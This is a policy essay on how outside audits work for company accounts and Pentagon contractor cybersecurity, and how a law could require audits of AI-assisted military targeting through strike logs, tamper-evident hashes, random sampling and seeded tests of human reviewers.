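Surveillance auditors mostly read the files of government agencies. A law covering every military AI vendor would also require audits of private companies, many of which would pay for their own. The United States already has outside checks on publicly traded companies. It was phasing in similar checks on contractors that hold sensitive Pentagon information until the Defense Department suspended those checks in July 2026. Audits of AI developers have barely started.

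### Company accounts after Enron

Enron, an energy company, used partnerships to keep billions of dollars of debt off its balance sheet, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen would have risked losing $52 million a year if it upset Enron's managers.

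Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must now certify, for each quarterly and annual report, that the report is accurate as far as they know and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

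The signature makes it harder for a boss to claim that she left the numbers to her staff, but it doesn't guarantee a conviction. The first chief executive charged under this provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires the audit firm, which can't sell the same client most kinds of consulting. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's five members. Most of the board's funding comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers.

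The board's inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They check whether the evidence in the auditor's file on a client supports the opinion the auditor signed, but they don't redo the accounts. If a retailer claimed to own $80 million of stock, the file should show that someone went to the warehouses and counted some of it.

### What the inspectors found

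The table gives the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies. Its figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* and *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*, Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

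| Audits inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | – | – | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | – | – | 33% |
| Small firms outside the global networks | 67% | 61% | – |
| All listed-company audits inspected | Nearly half | 39% | – |
| Audits of brokers | – | Over 75% | 66% |

A deficiency here means the auditor didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion, so the accounts may still be right. The board picks most audits because they look risky and only some at random, so the 39 percent isn't an error rate for American audits in general. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, adds that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

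CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that chance explains the 2025 drop at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits improved or the inspections became easier to pass, and the rates alone can't show which. The rate had already fallen in 2024, when the PCAOB credited its own efforts to drive improvement.

In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and give its work to the SEC, but the plan failed under the Senate's budget rules. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC later cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 percent. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the latest inspection results came with a mostly new board and inspection programme.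 A separate team could re-examine a random sample of the same files to check whether the inspectors had become more lenient.

Auditors have also cheated. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and rechecked those files. In 2024 the PCAOB imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm after hundreds of its staff shared answers to training tests, as the missile officers at Malmstrom had done. The PCAOB can also bar an auditor from working for listed companies.

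### Access to Chinese audit papers

For more than a decade, China kept the board's inspectors from seeing the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, arguing that the files might contain state secrets. The risk to investors became clear in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if inspectors can't check its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. Nearly 200 companies faced removal from US exchanges. China signed an access agreement in August 2022, and a team of more than 30 spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the files of eight audits. They found serious deficiencies in seven.

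The threat of losing access to the US market succeeded where years of requests had failed. The Defense Department could similarly threaten to stop buying from a vendor that refused to open its files. Threatening the department itself would be harder, because only Congress could do it, by withholding money.

The accounting rules barely cover military operations. Palantir is a listed company, so its auditor must check the revenue it reports from Maven, but has no reason to ask what Maven recommended at Minab. Most of these rules do not apply to privately owned start-ups.

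Smaller listed companies are exempt from having an auditor give an opinion on their internal controls. The GAO found in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost that exemption. Large companies pay more in total, but small ones pay more relative to their revenue.

### How contractors graded their own security

The closest existing model for a condition imposed on every military vendor is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It protects controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for a weapon part. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold this information have had to meet 110 security requirements, including controlling who can log in and keeping records of what users do.

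For years the Department of Defense mostly took contractors' word that they met its cybersecurity requirements. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) reports that government assessors had checked 357 organizations by October 2024, including the major prime contractors. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) cites an estimate of more than 337,000 affected contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small. Assessors had therefore checked about one firm in a thousand, although many of the firms hold only less sensitive information.

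Contractors' own scores could be very wrong. The scale runs from 110, for meeting every requirement, down to minus 203. In January 2021 MorseCorp, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was minus 142, but it didn't correct the number until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes an account that government assessors typically found scores 100 or 150 points below what contractors had reported. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that MorseCorp wasn't unique.

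### Certification levels and flow-down clauses

The department announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from self-assessment, then spent six years revising it. According to SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024), almost all firms at the middle level would need an outside assessor. The table compares the plan with the rules the Department of War now applies.

| Level | Information held | Security requirements | Planned check | Check since July 2026 |
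|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessor for almost all firms | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The same, for the most sensitive programmes | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors | Suspended |

A level 2 firm can win a contract with a score of 80 percent if its remaining gaps are of a permitted kind, but it must fix them within 180 days. A senior company official must also affirm every year that the firm still complies. This affirmation resembles the certification that chief executives sign under Sarbanes–Oxley, but it doesn't carry the same possible sentence of 20 years in prison.

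The main penalty is losing business. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), in force since 10 November 2025, bars contracting officers from awarding a contract that requires a CMMC level to a firm without a current status recorded at that level. The officer only has to look up the firm's status in a database, not judge its security. A rule for AI vendors could work the same way if someone other than the officer had already tested the product.

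The same regulation uses a flow-down clause, a contract term that a main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. As quoted by Byte Back (2025), the clause covers subcontracts for commercial products and services if the subcontractor will store, process or transmit the protected information. If Palantir wanted to hire a small firm to build a detection model and send it restricted files on enemy vehicles, it would have to confirm the firm's status before signing the subcontract. The firm would have to do the same with any company it passed the files to.

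The clause has three gaps that would matter for AI. Main contractors can't look up a subcontractor's score in the government database, so they depend on the subcontractor to share it. Commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt, which could include an AI model if the vendor sold the military the same version as everyone else. The 2024 rule covers only contractors' own systems, so it set no requirements for systems they operate on the department's behalf.

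The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to military suppliers but doesn't cover how the military uses their products. A vendor could get the maximum score of 110 even if its model often mistook buses for rocket launchers, because an assessor would check whether the vendor had secured its servers and wouldn't test the model's accuracy.

### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

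The second phase, which would have made outside assessments a normal condition of contracts, was due on 10 November 2026. On 13 July the department suspended it and set up a task force to review the programme in 60 days. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that contracting officers also had to remove the suspended requirements from contracts they had already signed. A memo of 3 September made this a binding instruction, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

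Cost was the main reason. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told the press that CMMC created "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small firm that needed an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that could assess itself. If the two groups are comparable, letting a small firm assess itself saves it about a third of the cost. Most of the money goes on meeting the requirements and documenting compliance, which firms still have to do.

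Other estimates are much lower. In 2024 the department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small firm about $105,000. It left out the cost of the security measures because contractors were already supposed to have them. At a House hearing on 18 November 2026, Lyndon Lattie said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs. That is just under $40,000 per employee, whereas the same total would be about $40 per employee at a firm of 5,000.

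Lattie still wanted to keep the standard. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he argued the government marks too much information as sensitive, so firms pay to protect drawings that don't need it. He said the task force had reached the same conclusion. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, but the pause was still in force at the time of the hearing.

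Many contractors had also expected a shortage of assessors. The plan in the 2024 rule was for only 135 outside assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth. But ISI Defense, which sells help with compliance, reports in *CMMC Bottleneck* that assessors completed 125 certifications in February despite having capacity for 1,496. The company attributes the gap to firms that weren't ready and took up assessors' time with advice and practice assessments. If that is right, training more assessors wouldn't have shortened the queue much.

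Davies made a better criticism at a conference in September. She said "Compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment describes one moment. An outside assessor who comes every three years can miss a server misconfigured last week. But a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness, and the person doing it also has a reason to be generous.

The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, told the department that self-assessment had failed. It has an interest in saying so, since its work depends on the programme, but MorseCorp's score supports the claim. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, just as listed companies choose and pay their auditors. The programme bars assessors from certifying a firm they helped to prepare in the previous three years, and government staff check the assessment companies' security.

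Some main contractors may keep requiring outside checks of their subcontractors even if the Pentagon doesn't. In a summer survey by Redspin, which sells assessments, 23.3 percent of main contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and 39.5 percent hadn't decided (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026)). Subcontractors could therefore face stricter rules from their customers than from the government. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) advises main contractors to check their flow-down terms for such mismatches.

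By contrast, the department is moving toward using private auditors for contractors' accounts. *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that a memo of 14 September would have the department accept a private accounting firm's certification in place of some of its own reviews. So officials regard private auditors as a saving when they replace government staff, but consider an additional check a burden.

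### Penalties under the False Claims Act

Contractors that exaggerate their security can still face a lawsuit. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law, lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A company that bills the Pentagon while hiding a breach of its contract's security terms may have made such a claim. An employee who knows about it can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of any money recovered.

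MorseCorp paid $4.6 million in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and a sister company, whose work included contracts for the Army and the Missile Defense Agency. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and an unsuitable cloud provider. It didn't allege that anyone had stolen data. The government could therefore punish a false assurance before it caused harm, which would also be useful for AI tests.

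Enforcement under the Act is slow, though. ILC's alleged false claims began in January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement. Liability also requires proof that the company knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A vendor that invented a test result for a targeting model would be at risk, but one that honestly ran a poor test probably wouldn't be. The Act also offers no way to penalize officers who carelessly approve a strike, because they don't bill anyone for it.

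### Audits of AI developers

Illinois passed a law in 2026 that places audit duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. California's legislature tried to require yearly outside audits in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public registry of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. Customers could use a registry to see who claims to be an auditor, but someone would also have to inspect the auditors' files, as the PCAOB's inspectors do, to find out whether their work is any good.

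States can regulate military AI only indirectly, because the Constitution doesn't let them regulate the federal government's military operations. California's vetoed bill would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract. A state's auditor could examine the commercial model that a vendor had adapted for military use, but couldn't demand Maven's logs from Centcom. If the vendor had retrained the model for military work, the auditor's findings might not apply to the version military staff were using.

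The federal counterpart is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The accord calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

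Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, and press accounts mention no body that would inspect the auditors' work. The accord covers how companies control their technology, with no reported duty to examine strikes. Palantir has not signed it.

Trump later chose Jay Clayton to lead the federal effort on these AI systems. Clayton chaired the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a regulator can check private auditors. He would need a law to do the same for AI.

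AI auditors also lack an agreed standard. A PCAOB inspector can fault a file for containing too little evidence because accounting has detailed rules about evidence, and a CMMC assessor has 110 requirements to check. An AI auditor may have little to check except whether a developer followed its own safety plan, and a developer that promises little will pass easily.

Independent funding for auditors is also scarce. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. Even an unpaid auditor has some reason to stay on good terms with a company if it needs permission to test the company's next model.

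Lawmakers have usually spared small AI firms by setting thresholds. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires safety plans and incident reports but no outside audit, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This threshold avoids the problem of the five-person contractor with a $200,000 quote. But like the contract threshold in section 1634 of the Senate's draft defence bill, it leaves out small firms whose models could do just as much damage in a strike.

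## How a targeting audit covering every vendor could be built

A targeting audit could avoid that gap if it covered every product that helps choose a target, regardless of the vendor's revenue. Congress would have to decide who has the duty to comply, who does the audit, who sees the results and what happens after a breach. These choices affect each other. For example, the auditor best protected from the president has no power to switch off a unit's software.

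### A duty on the department, a contract condition or both

A duty on the Defense Department would apply whether staff used Claude, Grok or a model the department had built. It would also cover the people who use the software, which a contract with a vendor can't do. But few people can sue the department for breaking such a duty, and the department can rewrite any part that Congress leaves to department policy. Section 1524 of the House's draft defence bill has this second weakness.

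A contract condition binds the vendor, and the department can enforce it by withholding payment. A condition can also fix a standard in place. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the company's contract holds the department to the weapons and surveillance policies in force at signing, even if the department later loosens them. But officials can stop applying a clause. A memo from the Department of War (2026), signed by one official, changed the purchasing rules on information security and cited July's suspension of outside cybersecurity assessments. The memo stays in force until someone rescinds it or writes it into the permanent rules.

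The government is already drafting one clause for many AI vendors. On 17 June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, proposed a standard clause for large language models. Holland & Knight (2026) expects it to apply across the agency's governmentwide contracts. The clause would protect government data and doesn't deal with targeting.

In the strongest design, Congress would put the duty on the department and also require a matching clause in every contract for targeting software. Contractors would have to include the same clause in their subcontracts. Only Congress could suspend the duty or the clause. Because Congress is slow to correct mistakes, the department should be free to update technical details, such as the format of a log, but not to drop the log.

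### Who would do the auditing

The Pentagon's inspector general already has cleared staff and an oversight role in the Iran war. The office became lead inspector general for the campaign on 12 May, 73 days after the first strikes, and the Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) is its first quarterly report to Congress in that role. However, federal law lets the defence secretary halt an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. A targeting audit would almost always need both. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

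The GAO works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head, who normally serves a single 15-year term. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. The GAO could therefore report that a unit's files were false but couldn't order the unit to stop using its software.

A new body could hire former targeting officers, image analysts and software engineers to work only on audits. It would take years to build, and the privacy board that lost its quorum shows how easily a president can disable a small agency. It would also need dedicated funding. LawAI points out that last year's defence law created a steering committee on AI without dedicated staff or budget, and that its busy members may hand the work to less powerful subordinates.

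Dividing the job between the inspector general and the GAO is probably the quickest workable arrangement. A permanent unit under the inspector general would audit strikes, and the law would remove the secretary's power to halt those audits. The GAO would re-examine some of the unit's files, as government inspectors do with the files of company auditors.

### Who would see the results

Closed reports to the armed services committees carry the least risk of a leak. They also limit what Congress can do, because members can't tell voters if they learn in a secret session that a tool keeps recommending schools as targets.

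The department could publish the number of strikes that used AI recommendations, the number audited, the faults found and the systems suspended, so that outsiders could see whether the audits were working. A similar 2024 proposal for weapons programmes, the Office of Senator Welch's *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act*, would have the department keep a ledger of AI systems and their risks, unclassified as far as possible, with a classified appendix. But totals can make an agency look better than it should, as they did when the FBI left some searches out of its count.

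Only individual cases would show how a decision went wrong. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. His family could learn from a redacted file what evidence the officers had. Releasing such files could also reveal how US sensors work, so some would have to be withheld for years.

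These options can be combined. The committees could receive full findings within 90 days, and the public could receive annual totals and, later, selected cases. The auditor should choose those cases, since a command would be tempted to publish the ones that make it look best.

### What would follow a breach

Suspending a system is the fastest sanction, and nuclear units already face something similar when they lose certification. But a suspension during a war could also remove a tool that was warning staff about nearby schools, so it should cover only one unit or one function where possible. For example, if a unit's ranking tool had no working log, the unit could lose the ranking function but keep the search for civilian sites.

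Congress can also withhold money. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 held back a quarter of the secretary's travel budget until the department gave the committees unedited video of strikes on boats, among other material. Withholding money from a war would be much harder. The spending committees would have to agree, and Greenberg Traurig reports that Rosa DeLauro and Patty Murray are in line to chair them from January. Chris Coons, who co-wrote one of the human-control bills, is the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel but may leave to lead the Foreign Relations Committee.

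Discipline is appropriate for falsifying a record, which military law already makes a crime, but not for an honest mistake by an officer who had an hour to read 40 files.

Contract penalties are appropriate when a vendor hides a test failure. The GSA's proposed clause would require written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That process is fair when a vendor files a report late, but if a model mislabels buses, the military should be able to stop using it while the vendor repairs it.

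### What the vendor and the military would each keep

A vendor knows how it built and tested its model, and the military knows how staff used it. The duties could follow that split:

| Subject | Vendor | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Gives each model a number and a cryptographic fingerprint | Checks the fingerprint at installation and records which units use that version |
| Tests | Hands over all results, including failures | Tests the model on its own data, with civilians in the scenes |
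| Changes | Gives notice of new models, new suppliers and known faults | Decides whether to test again before use |
| Use | States in writing what the product doesn't check | Logs inputs, outputs, approvals and rejections |
| Outcomes | Investigates the errors it hears about | Finds out what each strike hit and describes errors to the vendor |

This division works even on a classified network that the vendor can't see. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. One fingerprint can therefore identify a model for as long as it is in service. The software around the model, such as Maven, changes more often and would need its own fingerprints. Testers already compare each new Claude model's answers with people's, and the law could require them to keep the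 results for the auditor.

The military would also have to tell vendors about errors without giving away secrets. For example, it could report that a model often mistakes covered buses for launchers but leave out the place, date and sensor.

Before the Minab strike, there was reportedly confusion over who was checking for old intelligence. A written list of what a product doesn't check would address this. The law could also make a named officer responsible for checking how old the intelligence is, whatever the software does.

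Lugo and Davis found that current purchasing rules give programme offices weak or missing instructions on tracing models, governing training data and deciding when to retrain. They suggest listing the datasets and earlier models behind each product. Vendors may resist, and the GSA's proposal lets them leave trade secrets out of their documentation. Where documentation is incomplete, an auditor could rely more on testing how the model behaves.

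An audit might start a year after a strike, so old model versions need to be kept much longer than vendors normally keep them. PilieroMazza explains that under the GSA's revised clause, vendors would have to give notice of routine model updates and make reasonable efforts to let agencies use old and new versions side by side for 30 days after a major change, or 15 after a minor one. A model made of a trillion numbers takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, so storing it is cheap, but keeping the computers and software to run it is harder.

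OpenAI describes a different division, in which it runs its own safety software, supplies its models only through the cloud, and has cleared staff involved in the work. It argues that this lets it independently verify that the department respects its limits. An auditor would gain a second set of records to compare with the military's. But OpenAI chooses what its software checks for, and the remedy it names for a breach, ending the contract, would lose it a customer. The arrangement also can't cover a model that runs on a drone.

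### One strike's record, field by field

If a law listed the required fields, as aviation rules do for flight recorders, a record of the invented port-town strike might look like this:

| Field | Entry | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | Rocket launcher, first labelled by the detection model at 06:10 | Automatic |
| Evidence used | That morning's drone image, radio intercepts, a map five years old | Automatic, with file numbers |
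| Software | Each model's version and fingerprint, its full inputs and settings, score 0.91, rank 4 of 60 | Automatic |
| Second source for the yard's use | None | Analyst |
| Civilians nearby | Bakery across the road, expected number of people inside, distance and data searched | Automatic, confirmed by the analyst |
| Evidence viewed | Commander and lawyer opened the summary but not the map | Automatic |
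| Time spent | Analyst 11 minutes, lawyer 6, commander 4 | Automatic |
| Alternatives rejected | A smaller bomb (might not destroy the launcher), waiting until the bakery closed (launcher might leave) | Staff, with reasons |
| Warnings and disagreements | None | Anyone involved |
| Approval | Name, rank, 09:40, reason, any emergency override | Commander |
| Release | Bomb's serial number, coordinates, time | Aircraft |
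| Outcome | "Destroyed", proposed by a model at 11:00 and accepted by an analyst | Automatic, with later evidence added |

An auditor could find the main fault in minutes. The map was old, and nobody had confirmed from another source what the yard was used for. The unit should also keep a shorter record of each target it rejected, so that the auditor can compare those targets with the ones it approved.

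Marijan wants lawyers and operators as well as commanders to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review. The fields for time and evidence could help reviewers apply the standard in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which asks that the person approving a target have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". An amendment from Neguse (2025) called for a visible label on any recommendation whose reasoning people can't interpret, so another useful field could record whether the commander saw that label.

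### How chained codes reveal a changed entry

A unit that fears an audit might edit its log. Chained hashes make this visible by computing each entry's code from the entry and the code before it. A toy version starts from 100, multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose someone later changes the map's age from five years to one:

| Entry | Original value | Original code | Altered value | New code |
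|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the map, in years | 5 | 705 | 1 | 701 |
| Seconds the commander had the summary open | 240 | 175 | 240 | 147 |
| Time of approval | 940 | 165 | 940 | 969 |

The change to the first entry alters every later code. If the auditor received the code 165 on the day of the strike, a log that ends in 969 can't be the original. The auditor must hold its own copy of that code, because a unit with the only copy could alter the entry and recompute the whole chain.

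Anyone could defeat this toy example by changing a second entry to compensate for the first. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that. A unit could send its latest code to the auditor every few minutes without sending any of the log.

The chain can't show that an entry was true when someone made it. If an analyst typed that she had confirmed the yard's use from a recent image but had never opened one, the hashes would preserve her false statement. Automatic entries help because the software can record which image she opened, but if the database wrongly dates an old image to last week, the log will repeat the wrong date. The chain also can't reveal a strike that nobody logged, so the auditor would have to compare the log with the number of bombs released.

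### How many strikes to check

Suppose a command has N strike records, of which d are faulty, and an auditor picks n at random. The chance that she picks at least one faulty record is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no faulty record. For 2,000 records, the results are:

| Records sampled | 1 faulty record | 5 faulty records | 20 faulty records |
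|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 200 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 300 | 15% | 56% | 96% |

The total number of strikes has little effect on how many records an audit must sample. Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, according to Just Security. If one record in 100 were faulty in a set that large, a sample of 300 would include at least one faulty record 95 percent of the time.

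If the auditor sampled 300 of 2,000 records and found no faults, she could say with 95 percent confidence that no more than 18 of the 2,000 were faulty. But the sample would have an 85 percent chance of missing a single disastrous file, so she should also examine every strike with a credible report of civilian deaths and every use of an emergency override. She would need to count those files separately, because including cases chosen for their risk would distort the error rate, as accounting inspections show.

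The formula holds only if the auditor recognizes every fault she sees. If she misses half of them, the 96 percent falls to about 79 percent. The auditor must also choose the records after the strikes, so that staff can't prepare special files for her.

### Testing whether people really check

Officers who approve every recommended target without checking it can still produce perfect records. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong. An officer who catches every error approves 99, while one who checks nothing approves all 100. An auditor can't reliably distinguish the two officers by their approval rates or by how long they had each file open.

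Seeded tests solve this by adding cases with known answers. Airport X-ray machines, for example, show screeners images of weapons that aren't in the bags. A targeting test could mix 40 files containing planted errors, such as a school labelled as a barracks, with 40 sound ones. It would clearly distinguish an officer who rejects 36 of the false targets from one who rejects four. The sound files would catch an officer who rejects everything. With 40 planted errors, one officer's score would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way if it were near 50 percent. Testing ten officers would cut the margin for the unit to about five points.

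Running the tests during a war would be dangerous, because if officers failed to catch a planted file, a real school could be bombed. The files would need a lock that kept them from reaching an aircraft, and a commander might reasonably refuse to have them in her system at all. Exercises at wartime speed are safer, but officers may perform better in them than they would in war because they know they are in an exercise.

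The results would also show who needs to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm they have no ability to prevent. It separates the person who corrects a single output from the people who watch the system over time and those who enforce the rules. If good officers catch only 10 percent of errors when they have 20 seconds per file, punishing them won't help, and the command needs more staff or fewer targets. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the department study how AI affects its operators' performance, and such tests could be part of that study.

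### Leaks, workload and candour

A log of every target, source and rejected option would be valuable to spies. The best protection is to keep the log on the command's secure network and have cleared auditors work there. Vendors would see only the error descriptions the military sent them. Some risk would remain, since each additional person who reads the log could leak it.

The workload looks manageable if software fills in most of the record. One minute of typing for each of the 13,000 strikes on Iran would have taken 217 hours, or less than six hours a day across the whole command. A crew chasing a moving launcher could add its reasons afterwards. At five working days per file, auditing a sample of 300 strikes would occupy about seven auditors for a year, whereas auditing all 13,000 would require nearly 300 auditors. At $300,000 a year each, seven auditors would cost about $2 million. By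 comparison, the Department of War Inspector General reports that the munitions used in the war had cost $22.3 billion by the end of June.

Getting officers to record their reasons candidly is harder. An officer who expects punishment may stop writing down her doubts, or word each reason to protect herself legally. The law could punish false entries but protect staff who promptly report their own honest mistakes, as aviation safety inquiries do. Individual scores on seeded tests should guide training, not promotion, because missile officers cheated when their careers depended on perfect scores. These protections should not cover suspected war crimes, which would have to go to criminal investigators.

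### The president's authority over operations

A president could argue that an audit interferes with his command of the armed forces. The White House's *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* interprets duties to notify Congress before certain military actions as applying only where notice is feasible and consistent with the president's constitutional powers. A targeting audit mostly avoids this objection because it starts after the strike and requires no prior permission.

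Access to the records is more likely to cause conflict. In a dispute over European Command, the White House (2025) claimed constitutional discretion to prevent the disclosure of highly sensitive information. That claim is weaker against an inspector general inside the executive branch, but the White House would raise it again as soon as a congressional committee asked for a file. Congress could reply that the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces and control their funding.

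Suspending a system in wartime would be the part of the law most vulnerable to challenge. Congress could let the president keep the system running by signing an order that stated the reasons and expired after 30 days unless Congress extended it. This would weaken the sanction, but the president would have to take responsibility for using a system that had failed its audit.

### Who could go to court

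The families of people killed abroad would have a very weak legal claim, even though their moral claim would be the strongest. Federal law preserves the government's immunity from claims over combat, and judges usually treat the choice of a military target as a political question. Individual members of Congress generally can't sue over a law the executive ignores. A committee backed by its chamber can try to enforce a subpoena in court, but such cases often take years.

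Vendors can sue when the department harms them. Anthropic won against the department in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but that case concerned the department's treatment of Anthropic itself. A company paid to supply targeting software would have little reason to sue over a unit's failure to log a strike.

The GAO is better placed, because a statute lets it sue an agency for records. A judge dismissed its case against Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002, and Congress strengthened the GAO's right to sue in 2017. The president can still withhold some records, including those on activities he designates as foreign intelligence. A law on targeting audits would have to exclude strike files from that exception.

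If the law required the department to publish its totals by a fixed date, journalists and advocacy groups would have a good case for suing if it missed the deadline. The Supreme Court accepted in 1998 that people can sue when an agency withholds information that a statute entitles them to, and the New York Times got the military's files on civilian deaths through a lawsuit. A judge could therefore order the department to publish the number of strikes it had audited, but would be very unlikely to order a commander to stop using Maven.
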